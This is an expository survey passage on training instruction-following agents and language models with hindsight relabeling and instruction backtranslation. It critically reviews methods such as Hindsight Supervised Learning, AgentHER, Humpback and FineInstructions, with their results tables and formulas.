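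Some models respond usefully to targets outside their training range. In *Offline Adaptation of Quadruped Locomotion using Diffusion Models* (2024), such a target raised a four-legged robot's reward above what the same model earned without a target. This comparison does not show that the robot beat the best run in its training data. With one variant, many more runs also ended early.

Chance can also cause failure at a high target. In the gambling example, the target of 1 was in the data, but it labeled lucky wins as well as safe choices. The two-halves game involves no luck, but the target of 10 never occurs in the data, so a perfect imitator's behavior at that target is undefined. Averaging the scores of similar attempts fixes the problem in the gambling example but leaves the game's highest label at 5. Lowering the target can help with either problem, so it doesn't reliably tell them apart.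 Repeating the experiment without randomness is a better test, since only the failure to extrapolate should remain.

### What pretraining can add

Pretraining may teach a language model combinations that are missing from its relabeled data. Even if each record shows the agent moving one object, the agent might still carry out "put the plate in the fridge, then the mug" because its pretraining text included many two-part instructions. Most of the available measurements come from reasoning tasks without relabeling, often with small models, so they are only indirect evidence.

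*Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) controlled what a model saw in pretraining. A model that had seen two operations only separately scored 0 percent when it had to combine them, and reinforcement learning did not help. If pretraining included a modest share of combined examples, reinforcement learning could improve the model's performance on such tasks.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested something close to the map problem in four pretrained models, including GPT-4o. Fine-tuning taught them pairs of invented facts, such as who someone's spouse is and where that spouse was born. The models recalled each fact perfectly, but they did no better than chance on questions that joined two separately learned facts when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. They did well when they could write the intermediate step, which, like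 writing "B" on the way from A to C, turns one unfamiliar problem into two familiar ones.

The training method matters too. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models trained on problems with three chained operations and were tested on new combinations of two to eight. Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning fell rapidly as the chains grew longer, while reinforcement learning kept it about 40 percentage points higher on average. In a separate comparison on unfamiliar combinations, supervised fine-tuning alone scored 4.8 percent. Adding reinforcement learning raised this to 14.8 percent when it used single operations and to 42.6 percent when it used combined operations. Relabeling methods that use only supervised fine-tuning may have the same weakness, although none of these models trained on relabeled instructions.

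Reinforcement learning has limits as well. *OMEGA* (2025) found that it strongly improved separate mathematical skills but brought only limited improvement on problems that combined them. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found better results in programming, where a model learned to write simulations of bouncing objects. The model fully solved 60 to 70 percent of problems with unseen combinations, such as a moving box with gravity, but almost none that involved a new kind of motion.

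## Does relabeling in words improve agents that take instructions?

A program can relabel an attempt to move a box by copying where the box ended up, but when the goal is a sentence, a person or a model has to write the new one and may get it wrong. Agents trained on instructions written this way have improved, sometimes by a lot, but much of the improvement depends on what the method adds to the relabeled records.

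### Learning to write the labels

Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019), in *HIGhER*, trained an agent and a relabeler at the same time. The agent moved around a grid of ten objects, each with a shade, size, color and type, and received instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball." The relabeler, a second network, learned to write the instruction from the agent's final view, using attempts in which the agent had fetched the right object. When the agent fetched the wrong object, the relabeler wrote an instruction for what the agent had done. The agent stored the attempt under both instructions and learned Q-values from both copies, as in Hindsight Experience Replay.

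Without relabeling, the same Q-learner succeeded only about 10 percent of the time after 5 million steps. It soon reached 40 percent with a program that wrote perfect labels, and did nearly as well with the learned relabeler. The learned labels were about 20 percent accurate when the agent started using them, after 1,000 successes, and 78 percent accurate at the end.

To test how much accuracy mattered, the researchers took perfect labels and changed each attribute at random with a fixed probability. When that probability was 50 percent, only about one label in 16 was fully correct, but the agent still performed 80 percent as well as it did with perfect labels. A label with the wrong color may still have the right size and type, and on average 1.7 attributes were enough to pick out an object. The errors were random, so they didn't consistently point to the wrong object. The test doesn't cover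 consistent errors, such as always calling blue objects green, which might do more damage.

The relabeler needs successes to learn from, so it does not help in a task where the agent never succeeds. It also could not write instructions such as "Do not pick the red ball," because it learned to describe one outcome at a time.

### A language model as the relabeler

A pretrained language model can write labels from the start. In *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter model to relabel attempts in Craftax, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They turned off the game's own rewards. The language model read a text record of each attempt and listed tasks the agent had completed, such as "collect stone." A program then gave a reward whenever a step was close enough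 in meaning to the instruction, and a Q-learner trained on the results.

Across the game's 22 tasks, this agent succeeded 33 percent of the time on average, compared with 18 percent for the same Q-learner trained on the game's true success signals, which were accurate but rare. On "make wooden pickaxe," which takes several steps, the relabeling agent succeeded 77 percent of the time and the other agent 2 percent. The relabeling agent did worse on "wake up." Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its store of practice instructions, which held only ten at a time, so the agent could forget tasks that seldom came up.

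They also reworded the instructions, changing "Place table," for example, to "Ready the zone for making things by placing the special surface." The relabeling agent kept its lead. The other agents scored almost the same under every wording, but the researchers conclude that this was because they repeated a few simple actions whatever the instruction was. Steady performance under rewording is therefore weak evidence of understanding. The relabeling agent's scores could also be misleading, because an agent can complete several Craftax tasks in one attempt, and one that worked through everything it knew each time would also do well. Ruling this out would require checking whether the agent goes to the requested task first.

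The program that gave the rewards could also give them by mistake. When the researchers accepted looser matches between a step and an instruction, the agent learned faster at first but performed worse in the end, because it earned rewards for half-finished tasks.

### Hindsight Supervised Learning

The mug in the fridge comes from a method called Hindsight Supervised Learning. In this method, Li and colleagues used a language model with 1 billion parameters as the agent and one with 70 billion as the relabeler. The agent first learns from ordinary demonstrations. Each round of training then has five steps:

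1. The agent makes 18 attempts at instructions from the training set.
2. The relabeler goes through each attempt, keeping track of the agent's location and what it is holding, and lists every goal the agent achieved. The goals must fit one of six types, such as cleaning an object and putting it somewhere.
3. Each achieved goal produces a separate record, which ends at the step where the agent achieved it. Attempts that achieved nothing are thrown away.
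4. The relabeler marks each action in the record as relevant or irrelevant to the new goal.
5. The records go into a store of 100, replacing the oldest ones, and the agent trains on a mixture of these and the demonstrations.

The second step applies to successful attempts too, because an agent may achieve other goals on the way to the one it was given.

The relevance marks have two uses. The first is masking, which means that training raises the probability of the relevant actions only. The irrelevant ones stay in the record as context. The second is reweighting, which samples each record in proportion to

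w = (n/T)^0.8 × n,

where n is the number of relevant actions and T is the total number of actions. This favors long tasks and direct routes. A record with 4 relevant actions out of 5 has a weight of 3.3, one with 4 out of 20 has a weight of 1.1, and one with 10 out of 20 has a weight of 5.7.

The training loss combines the two kinds of data:

L = 0.3 × L(relabeled records) + 0.7 × L(demonstrations).

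Real demonstrations therefore still have most of the weight. Li and colleagues say that the method needs them to keep training stable.

### What the error bound leaves open

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the agent's choices can be from an expert's. Let Δ be the average distance between the two policies in the situations that the agent meets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

Δ ≤ √(D_E/2) + Cκ√(D_H/2) + Cδ, with C = 2(T − 1).

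Here T is the maximum number of steps. D_E measures how poorly the agent fits the demonstrations, and D_H how poorly it fits the relabeled records. The coverage ratio κ is large if the expert often visits situations that are rare in the relabeled records. The distance between the expert and a perfect imitator of those records is δ.

Training on more relabeled records can reduce D_H to zero but doesn't change δ, the difference between outcome-conditioned imitation and expert behavior. Only better records can reduce δ. Masking is meant to reduce δ, and reweighting is meant to reduce κ.

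The bound is too loose to guarantee much. The household tasks allow 40 steps, so C is 78, and the bound guarantees nothing unless δ is below about 0.013. It also isn't zero for an agent that matches the expert exactly. Li and colleagues correctly add that, of two agents that fit the demonstrations equally well, the one that fits the relabeled records better has the smaller bound, but its actual error could still be larger.

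### Results and controls

The household tests used ALFWorld, the text simulation in the mug example. In rooms absent from training, the success rate rose from 78.4 percent with supervised fine-tuning alone to 97.8 percent with relabeling. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the score rose only from 63.8 to 67.0 out of 100. Each WebShop attempt ends with one purchase, so there is at most one goal to find.

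A 70-billion-parameter model could help a small agent in other ways, so Li and colleagues gave the same large model to three competing methods. In one, it carried out the tasks itself. In another, it produced demonstrations for the small agent to copy. In the third, an adaptation of *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024), it labeled and filtered a fixed set of the agent's attempts before fine-tuning. The table also includes an agent that trained on its own successes.

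| Method | Unseen rooms, main run (percent) | Unseen rooms, average of three runs (percent) | WebShop, main run (score) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.4 | 75.9 | 63.8 |
| Also training on the agent's own successes | 76.9 | 57.5 | 58.4 |
| Large model acts by itself | 20.9 | – | 48.4 |
| Large model writes demonstrations | 88.8 | 79.9 | 65.2 |
| BAGEL, adapted for fine-tuning | 91.8 | 87.1 | 62.2 |
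| Hindsight Supervised Learning | 97.8 | 96.3 | 67.0 |

The large model was bad at the household tasks but good at describing what someone else had done in them. This supports the premise that relabeling is easier than acting, and means the small agent probably didn't just copy a stronger one. But relabeling takes a lot of computing time, accounting for 62 of the 98 seconds in an average training step.

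### How much of the gain came from masking

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. These are the percentage success rates in unseen rooms for different numbers of demonstrations.

| Version | 800 | 1,600 | All (over 3,200) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No relabeling | 55.2 | 64.2 | 78.4 |
| Relabeling without masking | 58.2 | 82.1 | 90.3 |
| Relabeling only the final goal of failed attempts | 67.9 | 72.4 | 70.2 |
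| Relabeling without reweighting | 80.0 | 88.1 | 93.3 |
| Full method | 83.6 | 96.3 | 97.8 |

With 800 demonstrations, relabeling without masking gained 3 points, less than the typical variation between runs, while the full method gained 28. In familiar rooms, the score was 62.9 percent with or without the unmasked records.

Li and colleagues explain that a weak agent wanders, often returning to the same cabinet. As with the simulated arm's detours, imitating the whole attempt teaches the wandering too, which uses up the agent's limit of 40 steps. A better agent wanders less, which would explain why unmasked relabeling gained more with 1,600 demonstrations. This fits the formula for the perfect imitator.

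These results are some of the most direct evidence on whether agents learn to follow instructions by imitating relabeled records. When the agent was weak, it learned very little from a true instruction attached to the whole attempt. It improved once the large model also marked which actions had contributed to the result. In the mug log, a relabeler that saw the housemate move the mug could mark "leave it on the counter" as irrelevant. The agent would then no longer learn from the 40 lucky records to leave the mug out. Its preference for actions that cause the result would come from the relabeler's judgment, which isn't in the instruction itself.

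Masking is a crude form of that judgment. An action can be relevant but inefficient, such as buying several items one at a time, and the relabeler cannot mark it as worse than the alternative.

Relabeling only failures, which is closest to the usual idea of learning from mistakes, stopped helping as the number of demonstrations increased. With all the demonstrations, it did 8 points worse than no relabeling. Li and colleagues point out that a stronger agent fails less often, which leaves fewer attempts to relabel. This explains why the gain would shrink, but not why relabeling would make the agent worse.

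### Goals that rarely happen by accident

Relabeling can only teach an agent to do what it already does sometimes. With 800 demonstrations, the full method succeeded every time on "put" goals, the most common in the relabeled records, but only 54.85 percent of the time on "examine" goals, where the agent has to hold an object and turn on a lamp. Agents seldom do this by chance, so "examine" goals made up less than 5 percent of the relabeled records. They were also the rarest goals in the demonstrations, so relabeling preserved an existing imbalance. Success was also lower on goals that required putting two objects in the same place, since an agent that places one object has completed only half of the task.

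The relabeler also had a fairly easy task in the check described earlier, where 90 percent of 200 labels were correct. It had a list of the six goal types and only had to recognize them. All the test instructions came from those types too, so only the rooms were "unseen", and the results are little evidence of how well the agent would follow instructions unlike those in training. Outside a benchmark, there may be no such list. Li and colleagues note that an unintended goal could be useless or even malicious, so a relabeler might need to filter out accurate descriptions of harmful behavior.

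### Relabeling on websites

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) lets the relabeler write instructions freely. GPT-3.5 failed 3,000 attempts at tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks such as shopping and using forums. In one example, it had to find copper wire for under $5 per kilogram with a minimum order below 100 kilograms, but no supplier it found met both conditions. The relabeler's new instruction was to compare suppliers and report the price of the one with the smallest minimum order, which it had done correctly.

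A program first discards attempts with serious errors. One language model then lists what each remaining attempt achieved and writes an instruction as its label. A model from a different developer checks whether the attempt satisfies the instruction, and labels that fail this check are rejected. Human annotators judged 97.1 percent of the accepted WebArena labels valid, compared with 94.1 percent when only one model did the checking. The filter also discarded usable data, since 38.7 percent of the rejected labels were valid.

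The trained models then attempted 200 tasks that were not used to collect data. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training data | Success (percent) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8.2 |
| Failures with their original instructions | 13.9 |
| Successes only | 17.8 |
| Relabeling with random instructions | 20.4 |
| Relabeling without the confidence filter | 22.3 |
| Full method | 26.5 |

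Training with random instructions scored 2.6 points above training on successes alone, which is about 30 percent of the full method's gain. So some of the improvement came from practice at using websites, whatever the instruction said. Even training on failed attempts with their original instructions helped an untrained model. Ding describes random instructions as harmful because they scored 6.1 points below the full method. That gap is better evidence that the instruction's content matters.

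Label quality mattered here as well. Removing the confidence filter raised the share of wrong labels from 2.9 to 15 percent and lowered success by 4.2 points. Label errors seem to hurt imitation more than they hurt Cideron and colleagues' Q-learner, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

Besides imitation, the full method trains the model to give the attempt a higher probability under the new instruction than under the original one. As in Hindsight Experience Replay, this keeps the information that the attempt failed at its original goal. Without this comparison, success fell from 26.5 to 24.0 percent.

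With the single-judge version, training on relabeled incomplete attempts raised the success rate 11 points above training on successes, while relabeled attempts that ended in a tool error raised it by only 2. Repeating the process with the trained model's new attempts helped little, raising success from 26.5 to 27.9 percent and then to 28.2. The share of failures that could be relabeled also fell, because the better model's failures contained less that could be reused.

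### Changing the attempt as well as the instruction

BAGEL and a method called ECHO also start from what an agent did, but then change the attempt. The original version of BAGEL starts with random exploration of a website. A language model writes an instruction for the result, the agent tries to carry it out, and the model describes the new attempt. This repeats up to five times, until the same model, prompted as a judge, decides that the instruction and attempt match. The agent later sees the most relevant pairs as examples in its prompt, with no further training.

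On ten difficult web tasks, Murty and colleagues found that these examples raised the average score from 46.8 to 61.0. Labeling each exploration only once raised it to 53.0, so repeating the attempts accounted for more than half of the gain. Some wrong pairs remained, and removing them by hand added another 7 points.

The examples probably helped mostly by showing the agent how the websites worked. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 40.9 percent with no examples, 41.4 percent with the instructions shuffled among the retrieved attempts, and 42.2 percent with the correct pairs. Matching each instruction to its attempt added only 0.8 points over shuffling them.

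ECHO, introduced by Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025) in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, goes further by having a language model write plans for goals the agent could have reached. For example, when an agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star, the model wrote a plan for fetching the star. Neither this nor swapping in goals from other trajectories is instruction relabeling in the strict sense.

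With ECHO, the agent keeps the shortest plan for each goal in its prompt. In a grid world with four rooms, this raised the average reward by 80 percent over an agent without memory. Hu and colleagues tested 40 of the plans, and the agent reached the goal with 34 of them. Two of the six failures came from impossible steps, and in the other four the agent departed from the plan. The objects were always in the same places, so the plans worked rather like a map. In a second test, where the agent had to gather information from simulated colleagues, a simpler method of writing notes after each attempt was more accurate than ECHO.

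| | AgentHER | BAGEL | ECHO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happens to the attempt | Kept unchanged | Repeated under the new instruction | Rewritten as a short plan |
| Check on the label | A second, different model must agree | The same model acts as judge | The model may decline to write a plan |
| How the agent uses it | Fine-tuning | Examples in the prompt | Plans in the prompt |
| Main gain | 17.8 to 26.5 percent, over training on successes | 46.8 to 61.0, over no examples | 80 percent more reward, over no memory |

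A stricter check is to give the agent the new instruction and see whether it succeeds. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) did this with failed attempts and found that about half passed after the task was rewritten. A failure in this check could mean that the label is wrong, or that the agent did the task by accident the first time and can't do it on request.

### Reinforcement learning on relabeled instructions

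None of these language-model agents learned Q-values from their relabeled attempts. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead used relabeling with reinforcement learning, in robot models that take camera images and a written instruction. They started from GRPO, an algorithm that has the model attempt one instruction several times and favors the actions in attempts that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, none does better than the average, so GRPO has no actions to favor.

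When fewer than 80 percent of a group's attempts succeed, a model that can interpret video processes one of the failures and generates an instruction describing what the robot did. It then scores every attempt in the group against that instruction. Some attempts succeed under the new instruction and others fail, so the robot learns both which actions produced the result and which didn't, whereas a robot trained by imitation would learn only from the successes. The robot also keeps training on the task it was originally given.

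The method matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts on simulated tasks that had familiar scenes but changed instructions. When a physical robot had to put a green container in a bowl, the method raised its success rate from 0 to 56 percent in 160 attempts, compared with 22 percent for GRPO. The robot had often picked up a roll of tape regardless of the instruction, and relabeling turned those attempts into correct examples of handling the tape.

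The best evidence that the robot responded to the instruction comes from the task "close the microwave." At first the robot never succeeded, and the new instructions given to its attempts included "Put the mug inside the microwave." A robot that ignored its instructions might have learned from this to move the mug every time. Instead, as success at closing the microwave rose to 94 percent, the robot stopped going for the mug when told to close the microwave. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions between groups, keeping the attempts and their scores the same, success fell to 0 percent. In this task, unlike in BAGEL's prompts, the instructions had to match the behavior.

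Letting the relabeler abstain also helped. It could report that the robot had done nothing of interest, or that an attempt's success was unclear. Removing either option reduced the gains, because without the first, idle attempts were mislabeled as successes, and without the second, unclear videos received arbitrary scores.

Xu and colleagues also adapted Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, an imitation method for language models, to one group of robot tasks. The adapted method reached a 1.5 percent success rate after 20 training steps, compared with 22.8 percent for GRPO and 29.1 percent for their own method. Reinforcement learning did better, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of imitation, because the other two methods also learned from rewards on the commanded tasks.

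Relabeling had a modest advantage over GRPO in a small test of unfamiliar instructions. Xu and colleagues took robots trained on one group of tasks and gave them eight instructions from another group, with new tasks and scenes. Relabeling did better on five instructions, the same on two and worse on one.

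## Can instructions written for existing text produce an instruction-following model?

Instruction backtranslation has a model write instructions for existing web text. Unlike a relabeled attempt, which comes from an agent that was trying to do a task, this text was never a response to an instruction. The name comes from machine translation, where researchers take good sentences in the target language, machine-translate them back into the source language, and train on the pairs. The machine's mistakes end up in the input, so the system still learns to produce sentences that a person wrote. A well-written web passage, however, can still be a poor answer to the instruction it is paired with.

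In April 2023, Köksal, Schick and colleagues published *LongForm*, an early example of writing instructions for existing text. They took 15,000 passages from Wikipedia and C4, a large web collection, and asked GPT-3 to write an instruction that each passage could answer. Questions from Stack Exchange, how-to guides and existing language tasks brought the total to 27,739 examples. They also added a length request, such as a number of sentences, to 30 percent of the generated instructions. These requests matched the passages exactly because a program could count the sentences. Constraint back-translation later extended this idea to other requirements.

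On tasks absent from training, such as writing recipes, the resulting models scored at least 35 percent higher on METEOR than earlier instruction-tuned models. METEOR measures how closely a model's words match those of a reference text, so a high score is little evidence that the model would respond correctly to a different instruction.

### How Humpback works

Li and colleagues, who coined the term instruction backtranslation later in 2023, used no stronger model to write the instructions. They built a model called Humpback from LLaMA, Meta's openly available language model, in five steps:

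1. They took 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. These are the seed pairs.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA to predict the instruction from the answer. This is the backward model. A second copy learned from the same pairs in the usual direction.
3. The backward model wrote an instruction for each of 502,000 web passages, each consisting of the text under one heading.
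4. The second copy rated every new pair from 1 to 5 as an example of how an AI assistant should respond. Only pairs rated at least 4.5 stayed in the training data.
5. A new model trained on the seed pairs and the selected pairs, then rated all the pairs again. The final model trained on the seed pairs and this second selection, which contained 41,821 pairs, or about 8 percent of the total.

The results were impressive at the time, though they are now mostly of historical interest. On 805 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the 65-billion-parameter Humpback's responses to those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, 83.7 percent of the time. The figure was 71.8 percent for Guanaco, which was trained on 9,000 examples from the same source as the seed pairs, and 95.3 percent for GPT-4 itself. Humpback scored highest among the LLaMA models that were not trained on a stronger model's outputs.

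The comparison between curated and uncurated pairs has held up better. Uncurated pairs did not improve instruction following at any scale tested, and a model trained on them without the seed pairs sometimes got worse as their number grew. Curated pairs produced steady gains. They worked no better than the same number of seed pairs, but training on both kinds worked much better than training on seed pairs alone. Instructions written for existing text therefore helped only after a model trained on human-written pairs had selected among them.

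### What the model inherits from the web

Wrong instructions are part of the problem, but the uncurated pairs would cause trouble even if every instruction fitted its passage. Let p_web(y) be the probability of drawing passage y from the web, and let b(x | y) be the probability that the backward model writes instruction x for it. A perfect imitator of the resulting pairs learns

p(y | x) = b(x | y) × p_web(y) / Σ b(x | y′) × p_web(y′), summing over all passages y′.

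The earlier formula for relabeled data applies here, with web writers as the behavior policy. If every instruction is true of its passage, a model that imitates the data perfectly will again follow instructions. But among passages that satisfy an instruction equally well, it will most often produce whichever kind is most common on the web.

Suppose a web sample has 900 shop pages about running shoes and 100 independent guides. The backward model writes the question "How do I choose running shoes?" for 60 of the guides and for 90 shop pages that explain how to choose a shoe before recommending their own brand. It gives the other shop pages instructions such as "Write a product page for a running shoe." A model that perfectly imitated these pairs would answer the question with an advertisement 60 percent of the time, because 90 of the 150 answers come from shops, and a larger sample of the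 web would not change that.

Real examples are similar. One Humpback passage advertises a business that coaches people with disabilities in sports. The backward model wrote an instruction in which the owner asks what to include in materials for parents. The advertisement could serve as those materials, but it doesn't give the advice the owner asked for. In LongForm, a writer who loves pizza rolls jokes about dying of them before 30, and the generated instruction is "Describe your favorite snack food." The passage fits the instruction, but a model that learned from many such pairs would write as though it had eaten the food it describes.

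In *HSS-Synth*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much training on raw passages can harm instruction following. They reproduced LongForm's method with a newer model as the relabeler, then tested several fine-tuned models on IFEval and Collie, two benchmarks whose requirements a program can check. The table gives average scores in percent, with their own method in the last column.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on LongForm-style pairs | After training on HSS-Synth |
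| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 10.9 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.3 | 25.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.7 |

Training on instructions written for existing text made all three models worse at following instructions. Peng and colleagues had selected the passages with a detailed quality rubric and used a language model to clean them up, but even an excellent essay can be unlike a response. Length may also have contributed, because the LongForm-style outputs averaged about 2,700 tokens, and a model that has learned to write at that length will probably fail to follow requests for a short answer.

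### Filtering, tagging and rewriting

Filtering multiplies each pair's weight by the probability that the curator keeps it. Li and colleagues tested their curators on 250 pairs, 50 of which an expert had judged good. The second-round curator kept 44 percent of the good pairs, and 52 percent of the pairs it kept were good, which implies that it kept about 10 percent of the bad ones. If it kept guides at the rate for good pairs and shop pages at the rate for bad ones, about 26 guides and 9 shop pages would remain for the shoe question. The share of advertisements would fall from 60 to about 25 percent. GPT-4 was a much better curator on the same test, and at its rates the share would fall to about 5 percent.

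Humpback's curator therefore still passed almost as many bad pairs as good ones, yet its selections improved the model. Its scoring prompt also covers more than whether the instruction fits the output. Promotional text gets the lowest score, as does an answer based on someone else's personal experience. A helpful answer that reads like an excerpt from a blog gets a 3, which is too low to be kept. So curation removes wrong labels and also shifts the outputs toward an assistant's style. The experiments do not separate these two effects, and either could account for much of the gain.

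Source tags identify where each pair came from without changing the pair itself. Li and colleagues added "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant" to the seed pairs and "Answer with knowledge from web search" to the web pairs. A model that imitated its training data perfectly would learn a separate distribution for each tag. With the assistant tag, it would produce answers exactly like the seed answers, so the web pairs could help only through generalization between the tags.

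Using both tags at once gave the best results, although that combination never occurred in training. The win rate was 66.5 percent with both tags, 62.7 percent with the assistant tag alone, and 60.0 percent for a model trained without tags. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so this is only modest evidence that tags help.

Neither filtering nor tagging can produce a kind of answer that the web lacks. Rewriting can. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, generated instructions in the same way as Humpback, then gave each instruction and its passage to Llama-2-70B-chat, which already followed instructions. They told it to improve the passage as a response, copying text where possible and trying not to add facts. If r(y′ | x, y) is the probability that this model turns passage y into response y′, a perfect imitator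 learns

p(y′ | x) ∝ Σ p_web(y) × b(x | y) × r(y′ | x, y), summing over passages y.

A response can now take its facts from the shop page and its style from the rewriting model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to those of text-davinci-003. The smaller model trained on 12,800 pairs and the larger one on 51,200.

| Treatment of the pairs | Llama-2-7B (percent) | Llama-2-70B (percent) |
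| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered | 71.7 | 87.4 |
| Rewritten | 73.4 | 90.5 |
| Filtered, then rewritten | 74.4 | 91.7 |

With 805 prompts, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points for the smaller model, so differences between its scores are hard to interpret. The larger model's results are better evidence that rewriting helped more than filtering.

Rewriting can improve a response, but it can also add errors. In one example, the instruction asked about the Chicago Symphony Orchestra's first tour of Russia and Eastern Europe, and the passage was a cluttered page from a blog archive. The rewritten response gave the page's date of 1990 and named two recordings, but it kept a paragraph congratulating a conductor on an unrelated award. Llama-2-70B-chat, answering without the page, gave the date as 1971. In another example, the model turned a one-sentence announcement that Apple had bought the music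 app Shazam into a long press release with quotations from executives that were not in the source.

When a model rewrites the output to suit the instruction, the experiment also no longer tests relabeling in the strict sense, because some of the student's compliance comes from the rewriting model. When Nguyen and colleagues used a smaller or less thoroughly trained model for the rewriting, the student did worse.

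### Doing without seed pairs

Humpback's curator and backward model both depend on human-written pairs. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) was designed to remove that dependence. A program classifies any paragraph with a question mark as a question and everything else as an answer, and a language model cleans up both. Two models then train on each other's outputs, with the generated text as input and the original text as the target. The first answers the questions, and the second learns to recover each original question from the first model's answer. The second then writes questions for the original answers, and the first learns to reproduce those answers. An optional filter discards the 5 percent of pairs that the models reconstruct worst.

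The table compares this filtered version with backtranslation, using Llama-3.1-8B. The scores are averages over four tests of knowledge and reasoning. The backtranslation column gives the best of six versions, which started from 5 to 20 percent of the original pairs.

| Source of the text | Before fine-tuning | Backtranslation | Cycle-Instruct | Complete pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 47.1 | 50.8 | 54.2 | 55.0 |
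| Dolly | 47.1 | 48.0 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| Open Assistant conversations | 47.1 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| WikiHow articles | 47.1 | 49.6 | 51.1 | 51.0 |

Cycle-Instruct did better in every row, but the experiment's design limits how far this result applies to web text. Alpaca-GPT4 and Dolly are instruction datasets from which the researchers removed one half of each pair, so the remaining answers were already responses to instructions. WikiHow's how-to guides are also closer to an assistant's answers than most web text is. As Shen and colleagues describe them, the backtranslation baselines lacked the curation step that made Humpback work. For the conversations and articles, the "complete pairs" were not entirely human-written, because GPT-4o mini had filled in the missing halves.

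The result on Dolly points to a different weakness in backtranslation. GPT-4o mini rated the match between Dolly's answers and their backtranslated instructions at more than 9 out of 10, yet training on these pairs helped very little. Shen and colleagues found that the instructions were generic and had lost the details of the original tasks. An instruction such as "Tell me about this topic" can fit an answer but specify little about it. In the formula, a generic instruction has a high b(x | y) for many passages, so the model learns to give a mixture of those passages.

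### Backtranslation at pretraining scale

*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) turns about 18 million real user queries into templates by replacing specific names and details with descriptions of what should go there. For each web document, a search finds six templates that the document might answer. A small language model fills in the blanks and picks out an answer, at least 80 percent of which must be copied from the document. Another model rates the instruction-answer pairs and keeps those that score at least 4 out of 5. The final dataset has more than a billion pairs.

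This changes the distribution of both instructions and answers. The instructions resemble what users ask instead of what a backward model tends to write. The answers leave out menus, footers and sales talk if these fall outside the chosen excerpt, but the excerpt keeps its original style. In one example, the template becomes "what effects does diabetes have?" and the answer comes from a mailing list. The answer misspells "accompanied" as "accompied" and is missing a space between sentences. It is on topic, but a model that imitates it also learns the typing errors.

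Patel and colleagues then trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on nothing but these pairs. Every comparison used the same source documents and the same number of tokens. MixEval, which draws questions from many academic benchmarks, gave these accuracies in percent:

| Training tokens | Ordinary documents | Best earlier synthetic method | FineInstructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
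| 23 billion | 17.8 | 19.8 | 31.7 |
| 300 billion | 24.0 | 27.1 | 33.0 |

A judge model also chose the FineInstructions model's responses over the ordinary model's in 73.6 percent of comparisons at the smaller scale and 63.6 percent at the larger one.

Training on FineInstructions instead of ordinary documents seems to have made the model much better at doing what a question requires, without improving its recall of facts much. At 300 billion tokens, accuracy on TriviaQA, which tests that recall, was almost the same with ordinary documents (20.4 percent) as with FineInstructions (20.9). But FineInstructions raised accuracy from 13.6 to 38.0 percent on DROP, where the model must work out an answer from a passage, and from 28.0 to 45.2 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 25.

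However, these models had only been pretrained, and developers normally fine-tune a model on instructions afterward. The ordinarily pretrained model had seen few examples in the test's format, so fairly brief fine-tuning might close some of the gap. At 7 billion parameters, FineInstructions still led on MixEval, by 42.6 to 33.0 percent, but scored 4.3 out of 10 on a test of open-ended requests, compared with 4.4 for ordinary pretraining.

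Curation mattered less here than for Humpback. At 300 billion tokens, MixEval accuracy was 33.0 percent with the final filter and 33.3 percent without it, though the judge preferred the filtered model's responses 61.4 percent of the time. At 23 billion tokens, the judge slightly preferred the unfiltered model's responses. One likely reason is that earlier steps had already done much of the selection. The search targets documents that can answer a given template, and the model that fills in the blanks can reject a poor match.

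### Checking that the instruction leads back to the text

To avoid generic instructions, HSS-Synth requires its relabeler to specify the passage's subject, genre, length, structure and main points, and to give the writer a persona. For the pizza-roll passage, the instruction might be to write a short, joking post as someone who loves junk food. The instruction would then specify the style, rather than leaving the model to learn it from the passage alone.

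A language model next answers the new instruction without seeing the passage, and a checker compares this answer with the original. If the two don't share their core content, the pair is discarded on the assumption that the instruction left out something important. Finally, the model writes another answer while seeing the passage, which goes into the training data. This process produced 237,000 pairs in 14 fields of the humanities and social sciences.

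Peng and colleagues added these parts one at a time, using Qwen3-8B. The second column is again the average of IFEval and Collie, and the third is an average over eight abilities, including writing and reading comprehension.

| Version | Checkable instructions | Eight abilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LongForm-style pairs | 10.9 | 37.6 |
| Detailed instructions | 38.7 | 51.3 |
| Adding the check | 38.7 | 55.2 |
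| Adding answers written with the passage in view | 47.7 | 57.8 |

The check did not improve results on checkable instructions. It raised the overall average, but 60 percent of that gain came from tests with long inputs. The versions with detailed instructions produced the largest gain in the table, from 10.9 to 38.7, but they also appear to have used the model's own answers as outputs instead of the original passages. Peng and colleagues interpret this gain as strong support for detailed instructions, though the change in outputs may also have contributed. Changing only the outputs in the final step added 9 points.

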